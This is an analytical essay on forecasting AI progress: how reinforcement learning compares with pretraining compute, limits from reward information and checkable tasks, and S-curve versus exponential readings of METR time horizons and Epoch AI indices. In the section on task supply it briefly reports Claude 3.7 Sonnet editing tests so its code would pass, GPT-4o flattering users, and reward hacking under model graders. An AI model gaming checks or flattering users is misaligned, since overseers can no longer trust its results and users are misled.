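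RL might also let a model that uses tools find solutions that resampling its base model can't reach. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model with a search tool on 200 questions. On 100 test questions that needed two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality, the RL model scored 33.5% with one attempt per question and its base model scored 36.3%. With 64 attempts, the RL model solved 81 of the questions and the base model 77.

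Zhai and colleagues interpret this as RL expanding what the model can do. But the model gained only five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. On the same 200 questions, their comparison with supervised fine-tuning gives a firmer result, since the RL model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model couldn't, and the fine-tuned model solved only one that the RL model couldn't. They too conclude that RL worked by shifting weight among strategies the base model already had.

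### A multiplier that depends on the number of attempts

None of these experiments shows an ability that pretraining could not have produced. They do show that how much pretraining RL is equivalent to depends on how many attempts the model gets. On Minerva, the RL model beat its base model with one attempt, so matching it would take more pretraining, and its compute-equivalent gain was above 1. With 128 attempts, it did worse than its base model, and the gain was below 1. In the chess experiments, extra pretraining was also often a better use of compute than RL for raising pass@16.

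Users who can't easily check answers care mostly about pass@1, so a forecaster can reasonably use it. But a developer who can, for instance by running tests on code, can sample many attempts and keep one that passes. A factor measured at pass@1 would overstate RL's value to that developer.

### How much information the reward carries

A model learns very little from a pass or a fail. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) builds an argument on this. In pretraining, the model learns something from every token. The most it can learn from one is about 16 bits, the information needed to pick a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. This falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and Ord puts it at about 3 late in pretraining, when the context makes the next token fairly predictable.

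He checks the estimate of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, which he assumes has 10¹² parameters and was trained on 10¹³ tokens of text. The parameters can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, which is also 3 bits per token.

In RL, a pass-or-fail check gives at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens per attempt therefore receives at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in late pretraining. Ord guesses that an attempt at a long software task takes about a million output tokens, which would make the ratio about 3 million.

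One bit is the most a check can reveal, and it does so only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate p, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The model solved the pen problem in four of 16 attempts, so each attempt gives 0.81 bits. A problem it solves 99% of the time gives 0.08 bits per attempt. Ord points out that training a model to be very reliable at something it already does well is therefore slow, although many practical uses need that reliability.

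Ord raises several objections himself. The count is an upper limit on what a model can learn, and a model may learn far less than that in pretraining. Developers can also give partial credit, which carries more than one bit. And bits differ in value, because whether a program works matters far more than the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

R1-Zero is a harder case for the argument because it gained 62 points on AIME 2024 during its main run, which counting bits would not have predicted. The model made about 5.3 million attempts in that run, so its correctness rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. By Ord's estimate, GPT-4 could have learned several million times more from its training text.

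The gain is less surprising if the base model already had the necessary strategies and RL only changed how often it used them. Choosing one strategy out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information. Teaching a model the politics of the Ming dynasty takes far more, and a reward signal is a poor way to provide it. On this reading, Ord's figures fit the view that RL mostly elicits abilities the model learned in pretraining, but they are little help in predicting how large the gain will be.

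If a developer goes from 10,000-token attempts to million-token attempts, each bit of reward takes 100 times as much compute. Progress could then slow as tasks get longer, even if returns on any one set of tasks stayed the same.

### Whether gains spread beyond the training tasks

Ord guesses that the lack of information will make the gains from RL narrow. A model trained with RL would become very good at the tasks its developers chose, with fewer unplanned improvements elsewhere than pretraining used to bring. He recalls that training DeepMind's agents with RL on one Atari game usually made them worse at learning another.

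Cheng and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained models on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma, trained on the same problems, improved on four and got worse on ten. Some of the changes were tiny, but Qwen's score on ACPBench, the planning test, rose from 54% to 66%, and its score on a tool-use test fell from 31% to 23%. Gemma's score fell on ACPBench and rose on the tool-use test.

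In one of Qwen's failures, a question asked for five facts about axolotls, and the correct response was a single call to a fact-finding tool. The RL model made the right call but then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, so the grader marked the response wrong. The model had probably kept its ability to use the tool but lost its tendency to stop after the call.

Supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 mathematics solutions did more damage than RL. Qwen got worse on ten of the 14 benchmarks and Gemma on all of them. RL therefore preserved more of what the models had learned in pretraining, but improvement on the training tasks didn't predict which other tasks would improve. Using a single number for effective compute requires assuming that performance on the training tasks and other tasks rises together.

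All 14 benchmarks have answer keys or fixed scoring rules. They test whether gains transfer to other subjects, but not whether they transfer to work that nobody can check automatically, such as business strategy or fiction.

### The supply of checkable tasks

Scaling RL uses up problems as well as compute, as Cursor found with Composer. R1-Zero's RL cost about $200,000 and used roughly 208,000 problems, or about $1 of compute per problem. At that rate, xAI would have needed roughly 250 million problems for the $250 million it may have spent on RL for Grok 4.

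A developer can avoid this by reusing problems or choosing longer ones. Khatri and colleagues reused theirs many times, and their runs levelled off. If every problem took 100 times as many tokens, spending the same $250 million would require only 2.5 million problems. But each pass or fail result would then take 100 times as much computation, so the developer would get less information for its compute.

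Good problems are also hard to find. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and AJ (2025) describe an RL stage in which Alibaba's Qwen team used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs. Each question had to be new to the model and as difficult as possible while still within its ability. Finding such questions takes a lot of filtering and repeated runs of the model, so even this small set required a large amount of compute. Where AI companies can't generate suitable questions, they hire people with doctorates to write them.

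Tasks that involve taking actions need an environment, the program or simulated computer in which the model acts and sees the results. The environment has to respond quickly, run for hours without crashing, stop the model from breaking out and be hard to cheat. According to Patel and AJ, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests for its code instead of fixing the code. Anthropic reduced such behaviour in Claude 4 partly by improving the environments.

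When a task has no clear right answer, developers can have another model grade each attempt against a written list of criteria. OpenAI used this method to train its models on when to refuse a request, and had more than 260 physicians write criteria for judging answers about health. Patel and AJ expect the method to open many new fields to RL. They also call such training more volatile, and say RL on users' preferences was partly to blame for a period when GPT-4o flattered its users. DeepSeek had avoided model graders for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, so RL may not scale as far on tasks graded by a model as on tasks with checkable answers.

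An RL curve would flatten with either a shortage of tasks or a limit in the base model, so a developer can't tell from a plateau alone which one it has hit. More pretraining may help with both, since it raised the smallest chess model's fitted ceiling on an unchanged set of puzzles. If the same holds for language models, better pretraining lets a developer get more out of each problem.

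## Forecasts that treat progress as a series of S-curves

If RL flattens, whether because developers run short of checkable problems or because the base model limits it, AI progress as a whole may not slow, since developers may have another method by then. Some forecasters see the whole history of AI this way, with each method following an S-curve and a new one taking over before overall progress levels off. They usually plot capability against release date, so their curves combine the returns to compute with how quickly developers add compute, unlike the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues measured within single training runs.

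### Sum, product and upper envelope

The forecast depends on how the curves combine. Suppose an old method reaches its midpoint in year 3 and a new one in year 9, and both follow S-curves with a ceiling of 10:

old = 10 / (1 + e^(−(t − 3))), new = 10 / (1 + e^(−(t − 9)))

| Year | Old | New | Sum: old + new | Product: old × (1 + new) | Envelope: larger of old and 2 × new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
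| 0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 59.9 | 10.0 |
| 12 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 19.5 | 105.2 | 19.1 |
| 15 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 109.8 | 20.0 |

The sum gains 4.5 to 5 points every three years until year 12, so the two S-curves add up to an almost straight line. Adding the curves makes sense when each method adds points to a score, as pretraining and RL do in the simplified joint law.

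In the product, the new method multiplies what the old one achieved. The total grows elevenfold in the first three years, then 2.7-fold, then 4.3-fold as the new method takes off, and 1.8-fold after that. Multiplication suits RL, which needs a pretrained model to work on.

The envelope describes rival methods, where people use whichever is better. The table doubles the new method's ceiling because otherwise it would never overtake the old one. The total barely moves between years 6 and 9. If the new method had come three years earlier, the envelope would have reached 10 in year 6 and 19.1 in year 9, with no pause. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the airspeed record as a real example. Three or four generations of engine raised the record in turn, and the last of them, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. The record still stands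 because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

### A time horizon made of two sigmoids

The most explicit forecasting model of this kind uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes human experts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, timed experts on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to models. The odds that a model with horizon h completes a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where β is a constant for each model. With β = 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes two thirds of half-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that a straight line fitted to its logarithm over time explained 98% of the variation.

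Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, refitted the same data in February 2026. They used the 15 models that had set a new best, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Their model is a product:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here d is the release date, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and base capability b and reasoning capability r are both sigmoids in d. For a model without reasoning training, r is zero. If γ₂·r is 3, reasoning multiplies the horizon by 4.

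In the fit, the midpoint of base capability was 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning capability was 6 June 2026. On this account, gains from more data and bigger models faded because scaling became too expensive, and reasoning kept the horizon rising. The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about 3 July 2026, after which the two-part model levels off while the exponential keeps climbing. Ge and colleagues also fitted a single sigmoid to the horizons, with no separate term for reasoning, and its midpoint was 6 June 2025, five months before the last model in their data.

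They present all this as a competing hypothesis. They say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. In their model, another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would keep growth going, and they leave it to others to judge whether one is likely.

They also prove a theorem about products of sigmoids that have the same steepness and evenly spaced midpoints. Before the earliest midpoint, every factor grows exponentially, so the product also grows exponentially, and faster than any single factor. Each time a factor passes its midpoint, the product's growth rate drops by the rate of one factor, so with three factors it falls from three times that rate to two, then one, then zero. After the last midpoint, the product stays at or above a quarter of its maximum.

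The theorem shows how a run of saturating methods could look roughly exponential for a long time. It fits the history less well than the fitted model does, because the growth rate of a pure product of sigmoids can only fall, whereas the time horizon has grown faster since 2024. The fitted model can speed up because the 1 in (1 + γ₂·r) keeps that factor from changing the horizon much until reasoning becomes important. The plateau at the end comes from assuming that no further method arrives, so the theorem isn't evidence for that assumption.

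Ge and colleagues compared the fits by mean squared error in the horizon. The last column shows the square root of that error, which is a typical error in minutes if they measured horizons in METR's usual unit.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two-part model with flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 |
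| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

This ranking is weak evidence, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the single sigmoid by minimising this same error, whereas METR's line minimises error in the logarithm of the horizon, and the two-part model was fitted to success rates on tasks. They also measured every error on the data used for fitting, and their models have more constants than METR's. Squared error in minutes also gives most of the weight to recent models, so the ranking mostly reflects a handful of models from 2025. Missing a 150-minute horizon by 10% adds 225 to the total, while missing a three-minute horizon by a factor of two adds 9.

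### What METR measured next

A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint. The single sigmoid reached its midpoint two months before GPT-5 came out, so its ceiling must be less than twice the horizon it gives GPT-5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses more tasks than Ge and colleagues had, put GPT-5 at 214 minutes. On that scale, the ceiling is below about seven hours.

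Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March and put its horizon at "at least 16 hours". METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction to its method in March cut recent horizons by up to 20%. Even reduced by 20%, the 12-hour figure would be well above seven hours, so these measurements contradict the single sigmoid.

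The growth rate also contradicts a single sigmoid, and it is a more robust measurement than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with uncertainty in the human completion times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. On a single sigmoid, the growth rate falls at every date and has halved by the midpoint. *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 analysis, instead found that horizon growth had sped up to about tenfold a year, from about threefold before 2024.

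METR's spring readings neither confirm nor refute the two-part model, because its distinctive claim was that growth would fade after June 2026. The model's spring forecast was too low, but so was the seven-month doubling that it tracked until July 2026. Extending that doubling from GPT-5 gives about 6.5 hours for February 2026 and a little over seven for March, roughly half of what METR found.

Under the formula, r can at most double after the reasoning midpoint. Base capability could also at most double, and probably had much less left to gain because its midpoint was 18 months earlier. If the model's horizon was about ten hours in June 2026, its ceiling is under 40 hours and probably nearer 20. Mythos Preview may already have been close to that, but METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" is a lower bound at the edge of what it can measure.

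Later evidence is somewhat against an inflection point in mid-2026, at least on tasks that a program can check. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came five months after the estimated midpoint. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. At a doubling time of four months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.4 in five months. Under the two-part model, that much growth is possible only if base capability still had considerable room to improve.

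Models did less well on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's critique of forecasts based on benchmarks, makes a similar point using OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Progress may therefore follow a flatter curve on work that can't be checked automatically.

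### Why nobody can locate a midpoint in advance

Alexander gives Ge and colleagues first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" because the next model released after their analysis landed far above the curve they had drawn. Second place goes to energy forecasters who kept expecting solar installation to level off, and third to United Nations projections in which the decline in birth rates repeatedly slows. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects that forecasters tend to place the turn at the time of their own analysis.

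He chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they can't show how often such calls fail. He also treats as a prediction what Ge and colleagues offered as an alternative. But the objection has a mathematical basis. Write the S-curve in terms of its ceiling H, its midpoint m and its early doubling time T:

h = H / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/T))

Long before the midpoint, the S-curve is almost exactly H·2^((t − m)/T), an ordinary exponential. If the ceiling doubles and the midpoint moves one doubling time later, the two changes cancel, so we can't tell from early data whether the ceiling is low and close or high and far away. The table compares S-curves that level off at 10 and 20 hours with an exponential, all with an early doubling time of seven months.

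| Months from the 10-hour curve's midpoint | Ceiling of 10 hours | Ceiling of 20 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| −14 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| −7 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 7 | 6.7 | 10 | 20 |
| 14 | 8.0 | 13.3 | 40 |

Fourteen months before the midpoint, the 10-hour curve is only 20% below the exponential. Measurement problems can easily hide a gap of that size. ErnestScribbler found, for example, that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Fourteen months after the midpoint, the gap is fivefold, which is too large to miss. A forecaster can identify the midpoint only after getting several readings from beyond it.

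Khatri and colleagues had the same difficulty within training runs, where their extrapolations began after a run had made about 90% of its gain. Ge and colleagues estimated a reasoning midpoint more than six months after the last model in their data, a date determined mostly by the assumed shape of the curve. Their single sigmoid failed even though its midpoint fell within the data, because only three of the 15 models came after that midpoint.

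The midpoint also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about exponential growth or "hitting the wall" need a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. He thinks AI capability has no such scale. For example, a sigmoid plotted in hours has an inflection point, where it stops getting steeper, but the same curve has none on the logarithmic scale METR usually uses, because there it bends downward at every date.

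METR's unit may be uneven as well. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty changes with task length. Difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-4 is at 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two years later, is at 60. Models passed through the range where difficulty hardly changed in the same period that reasoning training arrived, so some of the growth usually credited to reasoning may come from the unit. The uneven unit can't explain the growth since then, because the relation between length and difficulty is close to linear above 30 minutes.

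### Two straight lines with a break

A smooth change of scale can create or remove an inflection point, but it can't hide a sudden break in a trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for such a break in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score; the logarithm of METR's horizon; an index built from mathematics tests; and an index built from WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, predicted the later part, then added one more data point and repeated this. It ranked the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the next six months.

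On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times faster. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent RL has not focused on. The data also include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so a break would be hard to detect. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers.

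A compute multiplier would produce the jump in level but not the steeper line. However, the lines plot capability against time, so fast growth in RL spending could also make them steep. Epoch AI notes that models began giving longer answers in the same months. The break is good evidence that something other than a one-time gain happened in 2024, but it doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of inference compute. The test also couldn't easily have found a plateau, because none of the eight curves is an S-curve.

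The index has continued to rise steadily. According to Epoch AI, the frontier advanced by 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. It gained 12.4 points between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro a year later. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is 11 points above GPT-5.2 Pro after about nine months, or 15 points a year.

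The steady two-year rise doesn't support a turn in mid-2025, but it is much weaker evidence about a turn in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released three days after the estimated reasoning midpoint, scored 162.5, which put the frontier about 3.5 points higher than three months earlier. The old rate would have given a gain of 3.3 points, and half that rate would have given 1.7. The 90% interval for Fable 5's score alone runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is too wide to show whether the rate held or halved.

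The non-reasoning models also give some evidence about the base curve, whose inflection point Ge and colleagues placed in November 2024. Epoch AI's non-reasoning frontier rose from 126.2 with GPT-4 to 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in the year to February 2024, then to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 a year later. Base models were improving faster at the end of that series than at the beginning. The series ends with GPT-4.5, so it doesn't rule out a later plateau.

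Progress may be accelerating inside Anthropic, whose internal data METR examined from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and ruled out faster compute growth as the cause. But Anthropic removed much of the key evidence from the public version of the study, and METR warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. A commentary on the study, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the finding depends on unreleased models, and that the public models could show a single jump at Mythos with no change in rate.

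An index can rise while the skills it measures improve unevenly. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics part of ECI and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

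### How often a new method arrives

In a stacked model, long-run growth depends on how soon the next method comes, and fits to past data provide little information about that. Alexander discusses this timing in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, responding to people who think that human-level AI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far off. He lists neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer and language models in 2017, chatbots trained with human feedback in 2022, and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024 as landmarks.

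To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, which holds that a process nobody understands will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. His numbers match a version in which something that has lasted t years has a probability of t/(t + s) of lasting at least s more. Language models are nine years old, so this formula gives a 50% chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which is 16 years old, it gives a 50% chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five.

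He also applies the law to the overall trend. If the scaling era began in 2019, it has lasted seven years and has a 22% chance of ending within the next two. The law is hard to dispute as a fallback for someone who knows nothing else, but the answer depends heavily on the start date. Alexander says the count should start when the trend last changed shape, and Epoch AI found such a change in 2024. Counting from then, the current trend is two years old and has a 50% chance of changing again within two years, either by slowing down or by accelerating further.

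Counting from 2024 also moves the forecast for the next method earlier. If that method only has to be as large as reasoning training, the chance is 25% within eight months and 50% within two years. The last two gaps on Alexander's list, five years and two years, are at least compatible with that. But he made the list knowing which ideas had succeeded, and another historian might have left out chatbots or added something else.

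A rule for total ignorance is less useful here because forecasters know something about RL. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable share of compute spending. It still expected exponential growth after the slowdown, so its forecast falls between METR's line and the plateau projected by Ge and colleagues.

Alexander expects little delay between one method and the next. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the chips. The first reasoning models support his view, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero run cost only about $200,000. But he also says frontier developers won't risk a new paradigm while scaling language models still produces results. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while developers tried the ideas they already had. Progress would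 then slow before the new method arrived, as in the flat stretch of the envelope.

The switch to reasoning went the other way, if the dates that Ge and colleagues estimated are right. OpenAI released o1-preview ten weeks before their estimated midpoint for base capability. Their model contains only this one switch, which gives very little basis for predicting the next one.

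## Forecasts that put all progress on one effective-compute axis

Forecasters can avoid predicting the next method by treating all past methods as part of one trend. They estimate how fast effective compute has grown, including the gains from better methods, and project when it will reach the amount they think a milestone requires. The best-known models of when AI will automate AI research work roughly like this. They have one variable for training compute and one for software quality, so a modeller has to fit RL into one or the other.

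### Biological anchors, the Full Takeoff Model and GATE

In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a human brain and converted expected progress in algorithms into extra compute. Her median date for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

Suppose a milestone needs 10³⁰ FLOP with today's methods and the largest training run uses 10²⁷. Developers reach it in three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and in 4.3 years if it grows fivefold. In such a model, RL can change only the starting level or the growth rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that Cotra lowered her estimate of software progress partly because gains on benchmarks may not carry over to other work. Tom Davidson later made a similar argument.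 The same discount makes sense for RL, which has helped most where a program can check the answer. But a lower constant growth rate can't describe a gain that comes quickly and then slows.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE start from the same brain-based requirement and add AI's own contribution to research. Both divide research on software and hardware into many tasks and estimate how much effective compute separates an AI that can do 20% of them from one that can do them all. The software part then runs in a loop:

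1. Effective compute determines the share of research tasks that AI can do.
2. That share, together with the compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, determines research effort R.
3. Research effort raises software efficiency S.
4. Software efficiency times training compute gives the new effective compute.

In its simplest form, the third step is

dS/dt = R · S^(1−β),

where β measures how much harder each improvement makes the next. With β = 1, research effort has to triple every year for software efficiency to keep tripling. Davidson's original settings gave 2040 for human-level AI. Compute and software have both grown faster than he expected, and with newer data the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

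The loop has no step for RL compute. If a modeller counts RL as training compute, the forecast treats a FLOP of RL as equal to a FLOP of pretraining, which understates the early gains from RL that take little compute. If the modeller counts RL as software efficiency, the forecast attributes to research effort gains that came partly from developers using far more compute for RL, and so overstates how productive research was.

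The second mistake matters a great deal in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* because Davidson and Houlden hold compute fixed. Their result depends on r, defined so that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, progress speeds up without more compute. Their median for r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They also expect progress to jump to about eight times its 2020–2024 pace when AI takes over the research, with a range of 2 to 32.

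A developer with a fixed budget can't repeat the increase in RL spending. In the simplified joint law with g/b at one third (Ord's rate), effective compute is highest when RL gets a quarter of training compute. Moving RL from 1% to 25% of a fixed budget multiplies effective compute by only 2.2. An estimate of r that includes the full gain from reasoning models would therefore be too high for Davidson and Houlden's scenario.

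### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses METR's time horizon as its reference point in place of the human brain. It simulates past growth in effective compute, matches each amount to the horizon that models had reached by then, and extends the relation to the horizon at which AI could replace a company's whole coding staff, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. The rest resembles the earlier models, with an added variable for research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The model divides compute in fixed shares among training, experiments and automated coders, and treats training compute as a single quantity.

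RL affects the forecast through the horizon trend. If scaling up RL made horizons grow unusually fast for a while, the model will underestimate the effective compute needed to reach the Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, thinks this probably happened. He attributes the speed-up since 2024 mainly to the RL scale-up, and in December 2025 he expected growth to fall back toward its long-run average as RL became the majority of training compute. METR's measurements in spring 2026 showed no such slowdown.

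His forecast depends heavily on this question. In his sensitivity tests, the Automated Coder arrives in 2034 if horizons grow exponentially and his other settings are unchanged, and in 2030 with the four-month doubling time he associates with the RL era. He accounts for the question by judgement, outside the model. For several reasons together, he moved his own median a year later than the model's 2029.

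The model assumes that progress in data stays proportional to progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, another author, thinks a data shortage would delay the milestone a little. To account for this and for unknown errors in the model, he moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032. Corrections in January 2026 changed two comparison charts and shifted the forecasts slightly, but did not add RL as an input.

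A reader objected that the forecast left out a temporary acceleration, in which developers scale expensive methods from a very low starting point. The reply was that the uncertainty about the current doubling time already covers this, and that the median setting of 5.5 months is slower than the recent trend. This is only a partial answer, because a wide range of doubling times includes forecasts that are too fast or too slow, but none with a fast phase that ends when RL spending catches up.

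### One history read three ways

A toy projection can show how much the choice matters. It starts with two years of history in which training compute grew 3.5-fold a year, the rate suggested in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025). Better pretraining methods multiplied effective compute by another three each year, a common estimate, and reasoning training multiplied it by ten over the whole period, as Ho and Berg estimated for early reasoning models. Effective compute therefore grew about 1,100-fold (3.5² × 3² × 10). Epoch AI's capabilities index rose about 14 points a year in the reasoning era, or 28 points in two years, so each tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 9.2 points.

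Three forecasters could agree on all of this and still disagree about RL:

- **One-off multiplier.** The factor of ten is complete. Effective compute returns to growing 10.5-fold a year (3.5 × 3).
- **Faster software.** A factor of ten in two years is 3.2 a year, so software now improves 9.5-fold a year and will continue to do so. This is close to Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold for all software progress, which has an 80% interval from 2 to 50.
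- **Second input.** RL compute grew 1,000-fold, and at an exponent of one third this was worth a factor of ten. RL still uses only a tenth as much compute as pretraining. It catches up within a year, which takes a 35-fold increase because pretraining compute is growing too, and then both grow 3.5-fold a year.

| | One-off multiplier | Second input | Faster software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute, year 1 | 10.5 | 34 | 33 |
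| Growth in year 2 | 10.5 | 16 | 33 |
| Growth in year 3 | 10.5 | 16 | 33 |
| Total growth over three years | 1,160 | 8,700 | 36,600 |
| Index points gained in three years | 28 | 36 | 42 |
| Years needed to gain 42 points | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

After three years, the highest forecast of effective compute is 32 times the lowest. That gap is equivalent to 14 index points, or a year and a half's difference in the forecast date of a milestone.

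In the first year, the second-input and faster-software forecasts are almost identical, because catch-up spending looks the same as faster research. After two years, they differ by less than 3 points. The 90% interval for a single model's score on this index can extend more than 3 points either side, so a forecaster watching only the index might need three years to tell the two forecasts apart. A developer could settle the question much sooner by publishing its RL compute.

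Total growth in the second-input forecast would fall from 8,700-fold to about 4,000-fold if RL had already caught up with pretraining at the start, if RL had to fit within a total budget growing 3.5-fold a year, or if RL stopped helping as soon as it caught up. A smaller RL effect would bring all the forecasts closer together. With Redwood Research's estimate that overall software progress is about 4.5-fold a year, the faster-software forecast would end only 3.4 times above the one-off forecast.

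The index conversion may also flatter the one-off forecast, which gains 9.4 points a year. Epoch AI's non-reasoning models gained about 6.

### Stronger models without a new pretraining run

In all three forecasts, a better method raises effective compute as soon as researchers find it. The same is true in the Full Takeoff Model and its successors, which multiply training compute by software efficiency. In pretraining, however, an improvement usually has to wait for the next run. While discussing how to divide compute, one of the AI Futures Model's developers said that the software that matters is probably what exists when a run begins. He suggested that one frontier pretraining run a year might be a reasonable assumption. At that rate, an idea found at a random time waits six months on average for a run to start. If each run takes four months, the idea reaches a finished model after an average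 of ten months.

Developers can start a new RL run from an existing model. Redwood Research thinks most of the improvement from o1 to o3 came from more, and possibly better, RL, because o3's probable base model was not much better than o1's. Cursor built Composer 1.5 by doing more RL on an unchanged base model. If a developer starts an RL run every four months and each takes a month, an idea for improving RL reaches a finished model after three months on average. A month is not an optimistic assumption, since R1-Zero's main run took about eight days.

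The shorter delay would matter most if AI were speeding up AI research. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), three quantities determine how this feedback develops: its strength, how much harder improvements become, and the time it takes for a gain in capability to raise research productivity. Suppose each new model makes researchers 10% more productive, and the next model depends on that gain. Productivity then rises 12% in a year with a ten-month cycle and 46% with a three-month cycle. The real cycle would be longer, because researchers also need time to put a new model to use.

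RL can't shorten the cycle for every kind of improvement. Using a better architecture or better pretraining text still requires a new base model, and in the chess experiments a poorly pretrained model gained less from each increase in RL. RL runs may also get longer as the training tasks get longer. Redwood Research expects the opposite in the short term, because a developer that commits to a long run can't use methods discovered during it.

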